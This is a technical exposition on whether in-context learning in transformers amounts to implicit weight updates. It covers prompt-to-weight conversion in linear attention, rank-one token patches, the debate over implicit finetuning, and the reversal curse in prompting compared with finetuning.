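A layer that starts from $F$ instead of zero returns the same vector without processing the prompt. In the earlier three-token example, a layer that starts from the matrix with rows $(2,0)$ and $(1,3)$ returns $(3,0)$ for the third token without processing the first two.

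Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extend this to whole models in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*. They first find that new key and value projections cannot, in general, absorb the prompt. If all later tokens had zero vectors, they would write nothing, but the prompt would still contribute $F$. The same problem arises with nonzero vectors. If the later text is one token repeated $N$ times, the output at the last copy without a prompt is $N$ times some fixed vector, whatever projections the layer uses. With the prompt, it is $N$ times another fixed vector plus the constant $Fq$. The two outputs can agree for both $N=1$ and $N=2$ only if $Fq$ is zero.

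Chen and colleagues therefore add a new parameter, a bias matrix $B$, so that the layer computes $(B+\sum_t v_tk_t^\top)\,q$. Setting $B=F$ reproduces the prompt's effect after the prompt is removed. If the layer normalizes its output, a second bias replaces the prompt's contribution to the normalizing vector $z_t$.

The conversion relies on three assumptions. Attention must be causal, because otherwise later text could change the vectors of the prompt's tokens. The prompt must contribute a separate term to the normalizing total, as it does to the running sum $z_t$. The model should encode the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, since removing a prompt of $M$ tokens shifts all later text $M$ positions earlier. With rotary encoding, which rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position, the conversion rotates the stored keys back by $M$ positions. Chen and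 colleagues do not rule out absolute positions, but say they would need an extra correction.

For a model with many layers, the method runs the prompt through the model once and saves $F$ at every attention layer. The other layers process each token separately, so they need no change. With its saved matrix, the first attention layer gives later tokens the same outputs as it would with the prompt. The next layer therefore receives the same inputs as it would with the prompt, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

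The added biases amount to about 1% of the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues note that adding them is equivalent to giving a recurrent network a different starting state. The conversion leaves the trained parameters unchanged and keeps the fast weights that a linear transformer would normally discard after processing the text.

In their tests on linear-attention models of several sizes, the converted model's output scores differed from the prompted model's by 0.3 to 4.3 parts per million, which is rounding error. They also trained a 12-layer model on sequences of letters in which each of five trigger letters is always followed by a particular letter, chosen anew for each sequence. The model predicted those letters with 99.95% accuracy when the prompt showed the pairings, 2.23% with no prompt, and 99.95% again when the saved matrices replaced the prompt.

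Softmax attention has no finite matrix $F$, so the conversion for GPT-2 approximated the prompt's contribution with random features. Compared with the prompted model, the output scores had a relative error of 16.56% without the prompt and 9.17% after the conversion, so more than half of the error remained. The converted model evidently kept some of the prompt's content. When the prompt was "Bill Gates was born at Seattle, Washington", it continued "He is the CEO of" with "Microsoft", whereas the unconverted model named a cryptocurrency exchange.

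### The smallest patch for one token

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) obtain an exact result for softmax attention by putting the weight change in the feed-forward layer and requiring it to be correct for only one token at a time.

Let $a$ be the attention output at the query token without some part of the prompt, such as a set of worked examples, and let $a+\delta$ be the output with that part included. The difference $\delta$ is called the context vector. The derivation uses only the two output vectors, so it does not depend on how attention computes them.

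Leave out the residual connection for now. The first matrix $W$ of the feed-forward layer then receives $a+\delta$ with the full prompt and $a$ without the removed part. A patch $M$ makes up for the missing part if $(W+M)\,a=W(a+\delta)$, which simplifies to

$$Ma=W\delta .$$

Many matrices satisfy this equation, and Dherin and colleagues choose the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum. We can find it row by row. Row $i$ of $M$ must have the dot product $(W\delta)_i$ with $a$. Any part of the row that is orthogonal to $a$ adds to its length without affecting the dot product, so the shortest possible row is a multiple of $a$, namely $(W\delta)_i\,a^\top/\lVert a\rVert^2$. Stacking the rows gives the token patch

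$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

For example, let $W$ have the rows $(2,0)$ and $(1,3)$, with $a=(1,1)$ and $\delta=(1,0)$. Then $W\delta=(2,1)$ and

$$\Delta W=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The patched matrix has the rows $(3,1)$ and $(1.5,3.5)$ and turns $a$ into $(4,5)$. The original matrix gives the same result for $a+\delta=(2,1)$.

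The patch is an outer product, so it has rank one (or is zero if $W\delta$ is zero). One outer product is enough because the patch has to correct the output for only one input vector. The patch is also a full-strength delta write with key $a$ and value $W(a+\delta)$. It leaves the output unchanged for every input orthogonal to $a$.

### Why the patch depends on the query token

Both $a$ and $\delta$ change from token to token, so each token needs its own patch. This is also true of linear attention, even though its prompt matrix $F$ works for every query. When the removed part of the prompt has written $F$, the context vector is $\delta=Fq$, and the patch becomes

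$$\Delta W=W F\,\frac{q\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

The product $WF$ is the same for every token. The last factor is a matrix that turns $a$ into $q$. The patch needs this factor because $F$ acts on the query, while the feed-forward layer receives the attention output. If $a$ and $q$ were always equal, $WF$ alone would work as a patch for every token.

A single change of weights may be unable to give every token the correction it needs. Let $W$ be the identity matrix and let $F$ have the rows $(2,0)$ and $(1,3)$. A token with $q=(1,0)$ and $a=(1,0)$ needs the correction $Fq=(2,1)$. A second token with $q=(0,1)$ and $a=(1,1)$ needs $(0,3)$, but the first token's patch would give it $(2,1)$. The matrix with rows $(2,-2)$ and $(1,2)$ gives both tokens the right correction. A third token with $q=(1,1)$ and $a=(0,1)$ needs $(2,4)$. Its $a$ is the second token's $a$ minus the first token's $a$,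 so any matrix that is right for the first two tokens gives the third $(0,3)-(2,1)=(-2,2)$ instead.

For plain linear attention with no other text, we can rule out a fixed patch by doubling the query token's vector. The token attends only to itself, so $a$ is its value times the dot product of its key and query, and doubling the vector multiplies $a$ by eight. But the needed correction $WFq$ only doubles. A fixed matrix applied to $a$ would give a correction eight times as large, so it can't be right in both cases unless the correction is zero.

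Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint to Chen and colleagues' finding that existing attention weights cannot absorb a prompt. But Chen and colleagues wanted a conversion that stays correct for all later text, whereas a token patch is exact only for a single token in a single context.

### Residual connections and other block designs

In a real transformer block, the residual connection also carries the attention output past the feed-forward layer. A patch to $W$ can't correct that path, so Dherin and colleagues add $\delta$ to the bias at the end of the feed-forward layer. This part of the conversion only relabels the attention's contribution as a bias.

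For a stack of blocks, the patches are computed from the bottom up. Once patched, the first block returns what it would have returned with the full prompt. The second block therefore receives the right input for the query token and can be patched in the same way.

The formulas were tested in a 10-layer transformer with vectors of 32 numbers. Each of its training prompts gave examples of a different linear function of two inputs, followed by a new input whose output the model had to predict. Over 100 test tasks, the outputs of the patched and prompted blocks agreed to about $10^{-6}$. Since the equality is a theorem, this mainly shows that rounding errors stay small over ten layers.

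Many current models normalize the input to each layer. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, derive the patch for such blocks and for any token position, and confirm it in a 5-layer transformer on similar tasks. If $f$ is the input to the feed-forward layer without the context and $g$ is the input with it, the patch is

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(g-f)\,f^\top}{\lVert f\rVert^2}.$$

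Gemma, Google's family of open models, raises further problems. Its feed-forward layer has two input matrices and no final bias, and it normalizes its output before multiplying each entry by a trained scale. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives each input matrix a rank-one patch and uses the scales in place of the missing bias. If entry $i$ of the normalized output is $h_i$, its scale must change by $\delta_i/h_i$, where $\delta_i$ is what the entry is missing from the residual path. This is exact as long as no $h_i$ is zero, but a small $h_i$ requires a large change. If $\delta_i=0.5$ and $h_i=0.001$, the scale must change by 500.

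Goldwaser and colleagues also prove a general theorem that an exact patch exists if some change to the layer's parameters can compensate for any change in its input, and another can add any chosen vector to its output. The input condition holds whenever the layer begins with weight matrices and its input is not zero. The output condition holds if the layer ends with a bias, a weight matrix whose input is not zero, or trained scales that multiply a vector with no zero entries. The theorem covers Llama, Falcon and models that divide the feed-forward layer among several expert networks.

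One can also construct a block with no exact patch by normalizing the feed-forward output and then multiplying it by fixed scales. If the output has $d$ entries and no scale exceeds $m$ in absolute value, its length is at most $\sqrt d\,m$, so a patch can change it by at most $2\sqrt d\,m$. Attention can change the residual path by more than this, and then no patch can reproduce the change. Goldwaser and colleagues say that no real architecture has this design.

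They tested the patches on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and on Falcon-7B. One prompt asked for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. For each new token, they ran the original model with the full text, recorded the output of every block, and computed patches that absorbed the prompt and all the tokens generated so far. With 32-bit numbers, the patched Gemma model always chose the same next token as the original. In a common 16-bit format, their choices matched for 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable formula that relies less on the scales raised this to 100%. Falcon, which does not normalize the feed-forward output, did not need this formula.

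These patches save no computation, because calculating them requires first running the prompted model on the token. A patch for one token also cannot simply be reused for the next. Goldwaser and colleagues state that free generation with a fixed token patch breaks down because newly generated tokens change the attention outputs.

### One fixed patch for many tokens

To find a reusable patch, Dherin and colleagues collect $K$ sample queries for the same context and choose the matrix $M$ that minimizes

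$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert Ma_i-W\delta_i\rVert^2 .$$

This is the least-squares memory again, with the attention outputs $a_i$ as keys and the needed corrections $W\delta_i$ as values.

They tested such a patch on a single transformer block trained on the two-input linear functions, using between 1 and 100 sample queries. With few samples, the patch fitted those queries but did worse on 100 others. With more samples, the gap narrowed and the output on new queries approached that of the prompted model. The token-patch theorem does not imply this result, so the experiment is evidence that a fixed change can approximate this prompt's effect. But the setting is about as easy as possible, since one linear rule gives the right answer for every query in a context.

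In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to every layer of Gemma 3 1B. They added a penalty on large patches and used the average context vector for the residual path. Ten examples were enough to match the full prompt on addition and multiplication. The table compares the accuracy of the prompted model with that of the patched model without the prompt.

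| Task | With prompt (%) | With fixed patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
| French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Country to capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Invented dictionary, 8 entries | 100 | 99 |
| Invented dictionary, 16 entries | 100 | 98 |
| Invented dictionary, 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

A fixed patch also worked fairly well for rewriting toxic sentences politely. It reduced toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the prompt, but its rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference versions.

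The largest loss was on capitals, where the correct output differs for every country. The model could already name most capitals when prompted, so the patch only had to convey the instruction. Performance on the invented dictionaries also fell sharply when the test questions were worded differently from the examples that produced the patch. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to particular prompt structures. The patch seems to store a correction for certain attention outputs, and other wordings produce different attention outputs.

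### The gradient-descent form

As a prompt grows by one token at a time, the patch for a fixed query changes at each step. Dherin and colleagues show that the resulting sequence of matrices has the form of gradient descent, with a new loss at every step. They also point out that this form is automatic. For any sequence $W_{i+1}=W_i+G_i$ and any learning rate $\eta$, define the loss

$$L_i(W)=-\frac1\eta\sum_{a,b}(G_i)_{ab}\,W_{ab}.$$

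The loss has gradient $-G_i/\eta$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ adds exactly $G_i$. For example, a single weight that goes from 3 to 5 and then to 4 follows gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 on the losses $-2w$ and then $w$. Each loss is built from the change it is supposed to explain, and it has no minimum unless that change is zero. The same caution applies to describing linear attention's additive write as a gradient step.

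In special cases, the steps do reduce a meaningful loss. Dherin and colleagues adapt a construction from von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in which the prompt contains examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and a query $(x,0)$. A linear-attention layer uses each example as its own value, $(-\eta x_i,0)$ as its key and $(x,0)$ as the query, then adds the result to $(x,0)$. A final linear layer with the weights $(\omega_0,-1)$ gives

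$$\omega_0x-\eta\sum_i(\omega_0x_i-y_i)\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

This is the dual form of a linear layer after one gradient step from the initial weights $\omega_0$ on squared error. With $\omega_0=0$, $\eta=0.1$ and the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the step raises the weight to $0.1\,(2\cdot1+4\cdot2)=1$. The prediction for the input 3 is then 3, halfway to the correct 6. The final layer also turns the attention output, $(1.5,-3)$, into 3. A fixed change of weights can reproduce the effect of the examples for every query here because the attention output without the examples is the query itself. The construction proves that attention can perform a gradient step, but not that a trained language model has weights like these.

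For softmax attention, the evidence comes from a comparison with finetuning, following a 2023 proposal by Dai and colleagues that in-context learning resembles finetuning. Dherin and colleagues gave a trained one-layer transformer a growing number of examples of a linear function. They computed the token patch for a test query and, separately, finetuned $W$ on the same examples one at a time. The test loss fell similarly with both methods, and the two changes to $W$ pointed in similar directions.

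Similar losses are weak evidence, because any method that learns the function will reduce the loss. The similar directions are more informative. The patches for a query all use its attention output $a$ as their key, while finetuning uses the vectors that the examples produce, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that the patches and the finetuning updates align. But the result comes from one small layer on a two-input task, with a learning rate tuned for the finetuning run. A stronger test would also measure the alignment in an untrained network and with wrong answers in the examples.

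A second experiment replaced attention with a recurrent layer. With attention, each new example changed the patch less than the one before, whereas with the recurrent layer the changes did not settle. Dherin and colleagues suggest this explains why standard recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But the change in the patch is $W$ times the change in the context layer's output, combined with a fixed vector. The experiment therefore shows that the recurrent layer's output keeps changing as examples arrive, which we could see from the output without mentioning weights.

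### Equal outputs and mechanism

Dherin and colleagues state explicitly that the model never computes the patch. A normal run with the prompt produces $a+\delta$ but not $a$, so even finding the context vector requires a second run without part of the prompt. They call the updates "implicit" because a computation that the hardware does not perform would give the same output.

The patch exists under such weak conditions that we can infer little about mechanism from equal outputs. It works for untrained networks and for prompts with no task in them, and it reproduces the model's mistakes as exactly as its correct answers. In the formula of Innocenti and Achour, $f$ and $g$ can be any two input vectors, provided $f$ is not zero. We could use the formula to make the layer treat the word "cat" as if it were "dog", but this would not show that the layer had learned something about cats.

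The patch is not unique. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many updates give the same output, and that in theory patching the last layer alone would be enough. They prefer small patches spread over all the layers, partly because they are easier to interpret and numerically safer. Those are good reasons for choosing a description, but not evidence of where the model processes the prompt. In GPT-J, attention and the feed-forward layer process the same input in parallel, so the feed-forward layer never receives the attention output of its own block. An exact patch to that layer still exists, and it absorbs the entire effect of the block's attention.

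The formula also takes $\delta$ as given. If a prompt contains ten translation examples, attention must extract something useful from them before we can calculate the patch. Everything the patch contains about the examples comes from the context vector. Dherin and colleagues therefore seem to put the emphasis in the wrong place when they suggest that in-context learning may depend less on the internals of attention than on how ordinary layers can turn changes of input into changes of weights.

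To support a claim about mechanism, an experiment must test a prediction that could fail. If a model performs one gradient step on its examples, it should make the same errors as one gradient step. In the small case above, it should answer 3, whereas a model that finds the least-squares solution should answer 6. A token patch can be built for either answer, so its existence doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. Researchers could also look inside the trained network for quantities the proposed algorithm uses, such as the prediction error on each example, then alter one and check whether the answer changes by the predicted amount.

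Linear attention in its recurrent form passes a version of this test. The hardware stores the matrix $F$ and reads from it, so we can subtract one token's outer product from $F$ and predict exactly how the layer's output for a given query will change. A softmax transformer stores a list of keys and values instead, so the corresponding experiment would remove an entry from that list.

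## How knowledge from a prompt and knowledge from training differ

After a prompt, a linear-attention layer holds the sum $\sum_t v_tk_t^\top$, and a linear layer trained by plain gradient descent holds $W_0+\sum_t e_tx_t^\top$. The two sums have the same form, but the vector pairs in them differ in almost every other way.

| | Pairs from the prompt | Pairs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Key | A trained projection of the token's vector, $W^Kx_t$ | The input that reached the layer, $x_t$ |
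| Value | A trained projection of the same vector, $W^Vx_t$ | An error signal, which backpropagation computes from the loss |
| Number of pairs | One per token in each head, up to about a million | One per token position in every training step, up to trillions |
| Lifetime | Until the context ends | Until later updates cancel them or weight decay shrinks them |
| Removing one | Recompute what follows the deleted text | Retrain without the example |

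In linear attention, the match between a key and a query depends on learned projections. Their dot product is $x_t^\top(W^K)^\top W^Qx$, so $W^K$ and $W^Q$ can make a question match a name even if their input vectors have little in common. A trained linear layer has no key or query projections, so its keys and queries are the previous layer's outputs, and under plain gradient descent the match between them is just their dot product.

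A value from the prompt can carry any part of the token's vector, even if the model already had that information. An error signal, which serves as the value in training, is close to zero for anything the model already predicts well. It also depends on the next token, because that is the target, whereas a causal model computes a prompt value from only the current and earlier tokens.

Training adds far more pairs than a prompt does, but many of them are very small because much of the text is easy to predict.

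Developers sometimes move information from prompts into weights so that it lasts from one session to the next and takes up no room in the context window. *SIEVE* (2026) gives both reasons for its method, which trains a model to answer without written instructions as it would have answered with them.

Removing a pair is difficult in both cases, for similar reasons. *When Thoughts Become Memory* points out that deleting a passage from a transformer's context requires recomputing every later cache entry, because those entries already contain information from the passage. Blocking attention to the passage would leave that information in place. In training, too, later error signals depend on earlier examples. Removing a passage from a prompt requires one more pass through the rest of the prompt, while removing a training example requires a new training run.

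### Demonstrations written as a weight update

If the shared form meant shared behaviour, putting examples in a prompt should change a model's outputs much as finetuning on them does. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made this claim and described in-context learning as "implicit finetuning". They started from ordinary attention and dropped the softmax and the scaling factor. With the vectors of the demonstration tokens as the columns of $X'$ and those of the query text as the columns of $X$, the layer then returns

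$$\big(\underbrace{W^VXX^\top (W^K)^\top}_{\text{query text}}+\underbrace{W^VX'X'^\top (W^K)^\top}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big)\,q .$$

By the linear-attention identity, the demonstrations add a second matrix to the one that the query text produces. Dai and colleagues interpret this second matrix as a weight update. But the GPT models they tested use softmax, so the equation does not describe those models exactly, and the claim depends on their experiments.

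For comparison, they finetuned only the key and value projections. Without softmax, the finetuned layer returns

$$(W^V+\Delta W^V)\,XX^\top\,(W^K+\Delta W^K)^\top q .$$

Dai and colleagues treat this as another update to the same matrix. But every term in the update contains $XX^\top$, so finetuning can only change how the layer processes the query text, while the demonstrations add a term that doesn't depend on that text. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues couldn't absorb a prompt into existing key and value projections.

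The experiments used models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six text-classification tasks. Each model either saw up to 32 examples in its prompt or trained on the same examples once, in the same order. Dai and colleagues chose the examples and the learning rates that gave the best validation accuracy. The table shows averages over the six tasks.

| Measure | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters |
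|---|---|---|
| Share of finetuning's corrections that prompting also made | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Cosine similarity between the changes in attention outputs | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Rank correlation between attention weights on the examples | 0.19 | 0.21 |

For random changes or random weights, the last two measures were close to zero.

The first measure is less informative than it looks, because prompting corrected most errors. On one sentiment task, the smaller model had an accuracy of 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after finetuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. Prompting therefore cut the error rate from 29.5% to 7.3%, so it must have corrected at least three-quarters of the original errors. It would have made most of finetuning's corrections even if the two methods had nothing in common. Across all tasks and both models, prompting was more accurate than finetuning in 11 of 12 comparisons.

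The cosine similarities are above chance but low. A value of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no relation.

Dai and colleagues also added a form of momentum to attention by including a running average of past values. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They took the gain as further support, but also noted that the running average favours recent tokens, which could help a language model for unrelated reasons.

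### Testing the comparison again

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the cosine measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length one before subtracting the output without examples. Suppose that this original output is $z$, and that prompting and finetuning add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, orthogonal to $z$ and to each other, with squared length $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. Both new outputs then have length $2\lVert z\rVert$. After scaling, the measured changes point along $r-z$ and $r'-z$, and their cosine is

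$$\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert}=\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{4\lVert z\rVert^2}=\frac14 .$$

Two unrelated changes can therefore score higher than the averages Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

They then ran the comparison on untrained networks, which cannot learn in context. They also replaced the measure of attention weights with one that compares only the changes in those weights. The table gives averages over the five tasks they used for this test.

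| Model | Similarity of output changes | Similarity of attention-weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalization trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The output similarity is therefore not evidence of what the model learned. One possible reason is that both procedures build their changes from the same example tokens, which would produce some overlap in any network. The experiment did not test this. The attention-weight results are slightly more compatible with the original claim, since the trained model scored highest on three of the five tasks.

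Deutch and colleagues also noted that a prompt can change a layer's output only through that layer and earlier ones, whereas finetuning updates a layer with gradients that come back from later layers. They designed a variant of gradient descent that trains each layer on its own prediction of the next token, without signals from later layers. Across all six tasks, this raised the average output similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 and the average attention-weight similarity from 0.27 to 0.34. The scores are still low, and the variant also produced larger gradients, which may account for some of the increase.

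Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, based their objection on the order of the examples. Order matters in a prompt but not in a gradient step on a whole batch, because the step sums the gradients. Deutch and colleagues answer that order also matters in gradient descent on one example at a time, which Dai and colleagues used in their experiments. This refutes the theoretical argument, but Shen and colleagues also measured the effect. They put eight examples in ten different orders and recorded how much LLaMa-7B's output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied more with prompting than with finetuning, even when the finetuning optimizer processed examples one after another.

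In further tests on LLaMa-7B, Shen and colleagues compared the ten most probable next tokens. These predictions agreed more between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between prompting and finetuning. But this finetuning made 200 passes through the examples, so the result does not directly test the single pass that Dai and colleagues proposed. Finetuning also needed far more data than prompting. On a news-classification task, its accuracy rose from 42% with 8 examples to 69% with 512, and Shen and colleagues describe the higher figure as comparable to prompting with only a few examples.

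Both groups of critics distinguish Dai and colleagues' claim from the one in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), the source of the von Oswald construction in the previous section. In that construction, the gradient step trains a small model implied by the prompt's examples, not the transformer itself. The paper reports that small attention-only models trained on such tasks arrive at the constructed weights. Shen and colleagues doubt that this carries over to language models. In LLaMa-7B, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query projections to be zero, but they found that far fewer were close to zero.

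### The same facts in a prompt and in training

The result of comparing internal vectors depends on the measure used. A more direct test is to give a model the same facts, once in a prompt and once through training, and ask it questions about them each time.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In some facts the name always came first, and in others the description did. The training set had 30 facts of each kind, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. It also included other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that the order doesn't matter.

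| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The finetuned model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one, and more data and larger models did not help. According to Berglund and colleagues, models can easily infer the reversed statement when the original is in the prompt.

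Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), using Gemini 1.5 Flash and the same invented celebrities. They either put the whole training set in the prompt or finetuned the model on it, then asked the model to choose which of four names matched a description. The prompted model answered almost every reversed question correctly. The finetuned model scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always chose a name that had followed a description in training.

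Prompting had a smaller advantage in other tests. On a dataset of 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of all the nouns, verbs and adjectives, finetuning did better than chance on reversed facts. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped. If a model learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can connect eagles with birds without reversing anything. Prompting still did better overall, but it had almost no advantage on questions about categories for which the training set stated only the parent category.

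They also put the training texts in the model's prompt, asked it to draw inferences from them, and added these inferences to the finetuning data. Finetuning on the larger set often did better than prompting. The added sentences all followed from the original texts, so the original finetuning must have failed to make the information usable. The main experiments used only one model, and the invented words may have made its task harder.

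Other work finds less of an advantage for prompts. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) cites 2023 experiments in which prompting and finetuning generalized about equally well with the same model and data. It also cites a 2026 comparison of agents that learned from experience, in which agents that stored what they learned in their weights did better than agents that used an external store, especially on new types of question. These experiments tested skills as well as single facts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

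*When Thoughts Become Memory* offers a way to separate the possible reasons for such differences. It measures how many bits a memory $Z$ saves when the model has to predict the answer $Q$ to a new question, and proves that the average saving is

$$I(Q;Z)+\mathrm{KL}_0-\mathrm{dec},$$

for information in the context and in the weights alike. The first term is the information that the memory holds about the answer. The second is the most a model can gain by correcting its general expectations, for example by learning the format of the answers. The last is the loss from making imperfect use of the memory. Two memories can therefore contain the same information and lead to different predictions.

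In the paper's comparison on GPT-2, finetuning saved about 0.35 to 0.55 more bits per token than context memory did with the same data. The paper attributes this to finetuning correcting expectations that the context memory had failed to correct. On predicting air pressure around wing sections, a trained model did better in every run with 128 training designs, but with 32 designs a model that learned in context did better in two runs out of three. That test used different models for the two methods, so it cannot isolate the effect of where the information was stored.

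### From key to value, but not back

The outer-product form explains the failure on reversed facts as it did for ROME's edits, because a stored pair works only from key to value. Store one fact with the name as the key $(1,0)$ and the description as the value $(0,1)$:

$$vk^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix returns the description when given the name, but returns $(0,0)$ when given the description. It still contains the name, since its transpose would turn the description $(0,1)$ into the name $(1,0)$, but the layer does not multiply by the transpose during inference. In the terms of *When Thoughts Become Memory*, this looks like a decoding loss rather than a storage loss, although the paper does not discuss reversed facts in this way.

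In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for training. Their simplest model has one matrix $\Theta$ and gives token $y$ the score $x^\top\Theta y$ after token $x$. If each token's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, training on token $i$ followed by token $j$ raises $\Theta_{ij}$, but the reversed question depends on $\Theta_{ji}$. For random vectors of high enough dimension, they proved that the loss on the reversed pair stays high however well the model learns the original, even if it sees every other pair in both orders. By the same reasoning, a model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately struggles to go from A to C without writing out B, because it has to use the first answer as a new query.

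The error signals may also explain why the finetuned Gemini model chose the wrong names. When a name follows a description in training, the error signal pushes the output towards that name. A new description probably resembles the earlier ones, so it would retrieve those names as crosstalk. Lampinen and colleagues did not measure this.

Training in the other direction reduces the failure, as expected if the direction of the stored pair causes it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). With equal training compute, these models did far better on reversal tasks than standard ones. The training objective also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a model from the GLM family, which learns to fill gaps in text, reached about 80% on a reversal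 test where Llama scored 0%. A gap can come before the words that identify its contents, so this kind of training can require the model to predict a name from the text that follows it.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes a different cause, namely that transformers have trouble connecting their representations of a single concept. It reports that an architecture designed to fix this succeeds on reversals. The two explanations are compatible, because even a matrix that worked in both directions would fail if the vectors for "the director" as an input and as an output were largely unrelated.

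### What the formulas leave out

Linear attention also stores pairs that can be looked up only by key, so based on the outer-product form alone, we would expect the same failure with prompts. The difference probably comes from what the keys and values contain. The following account is inferred from the algebra, and neither Berglund and colleagues nor Lampinen and colleagues tested it.

Suppose a prompt gives a name and then a description. In the first layer, the description's token can attend back to the name, so its vector in the next layer contains both. Let this vector be $(1,0,0,1)$, with the description in the first two entries and the name in the last two. If $W^K$ selects the first two entries and $W^V$ the last two, the next layer stores the description as the key and the name as the value. Another head can store the name as the key and the description as the value, so the prompt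 memory can retrieve either one from the other.

In ordinary language-model training, the value comes from the next token. Here too, the vector of the description's token contains the name, but the error signal comes from predicting what follows the description, so it doesn't train the layer to return the name.

This account depends on more than one layer and on projections that training has adapted to such questions. If it is correct, a two-layer linear-attention model could learn to answer reversed questions about its prompt, but a single layer that doesn't mix neighbouring tokens could not. The formula for one layer doesn't cover the earlier mixing or the choice of projections.

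The keys of a trained layer also contain more than the subject of a fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) finds that changing a model's internal state as it processes a new fact during finetuning changes how it can later retrieve that fact. We would expect this if the state is part of the stored key, because a question then has to produce a similar state to get a strong match. The outer product describes the match, but we cannot use it to predict which questions will produce it.

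Softmax adds another difference in most current models. *When Thoughts Become Memory* shows that a transformer's cache can be expressed exactly as a change of weights, but only if the step sizes depend on the query. Softmax allows sharp retrieval, which may help a prompted model pick out one celebrity among thousands, but it does not prevent all interference. Lampinen and colleagues found that performance fell as the prompt grew, and for their largest datasets they gave the model only one document in eight.
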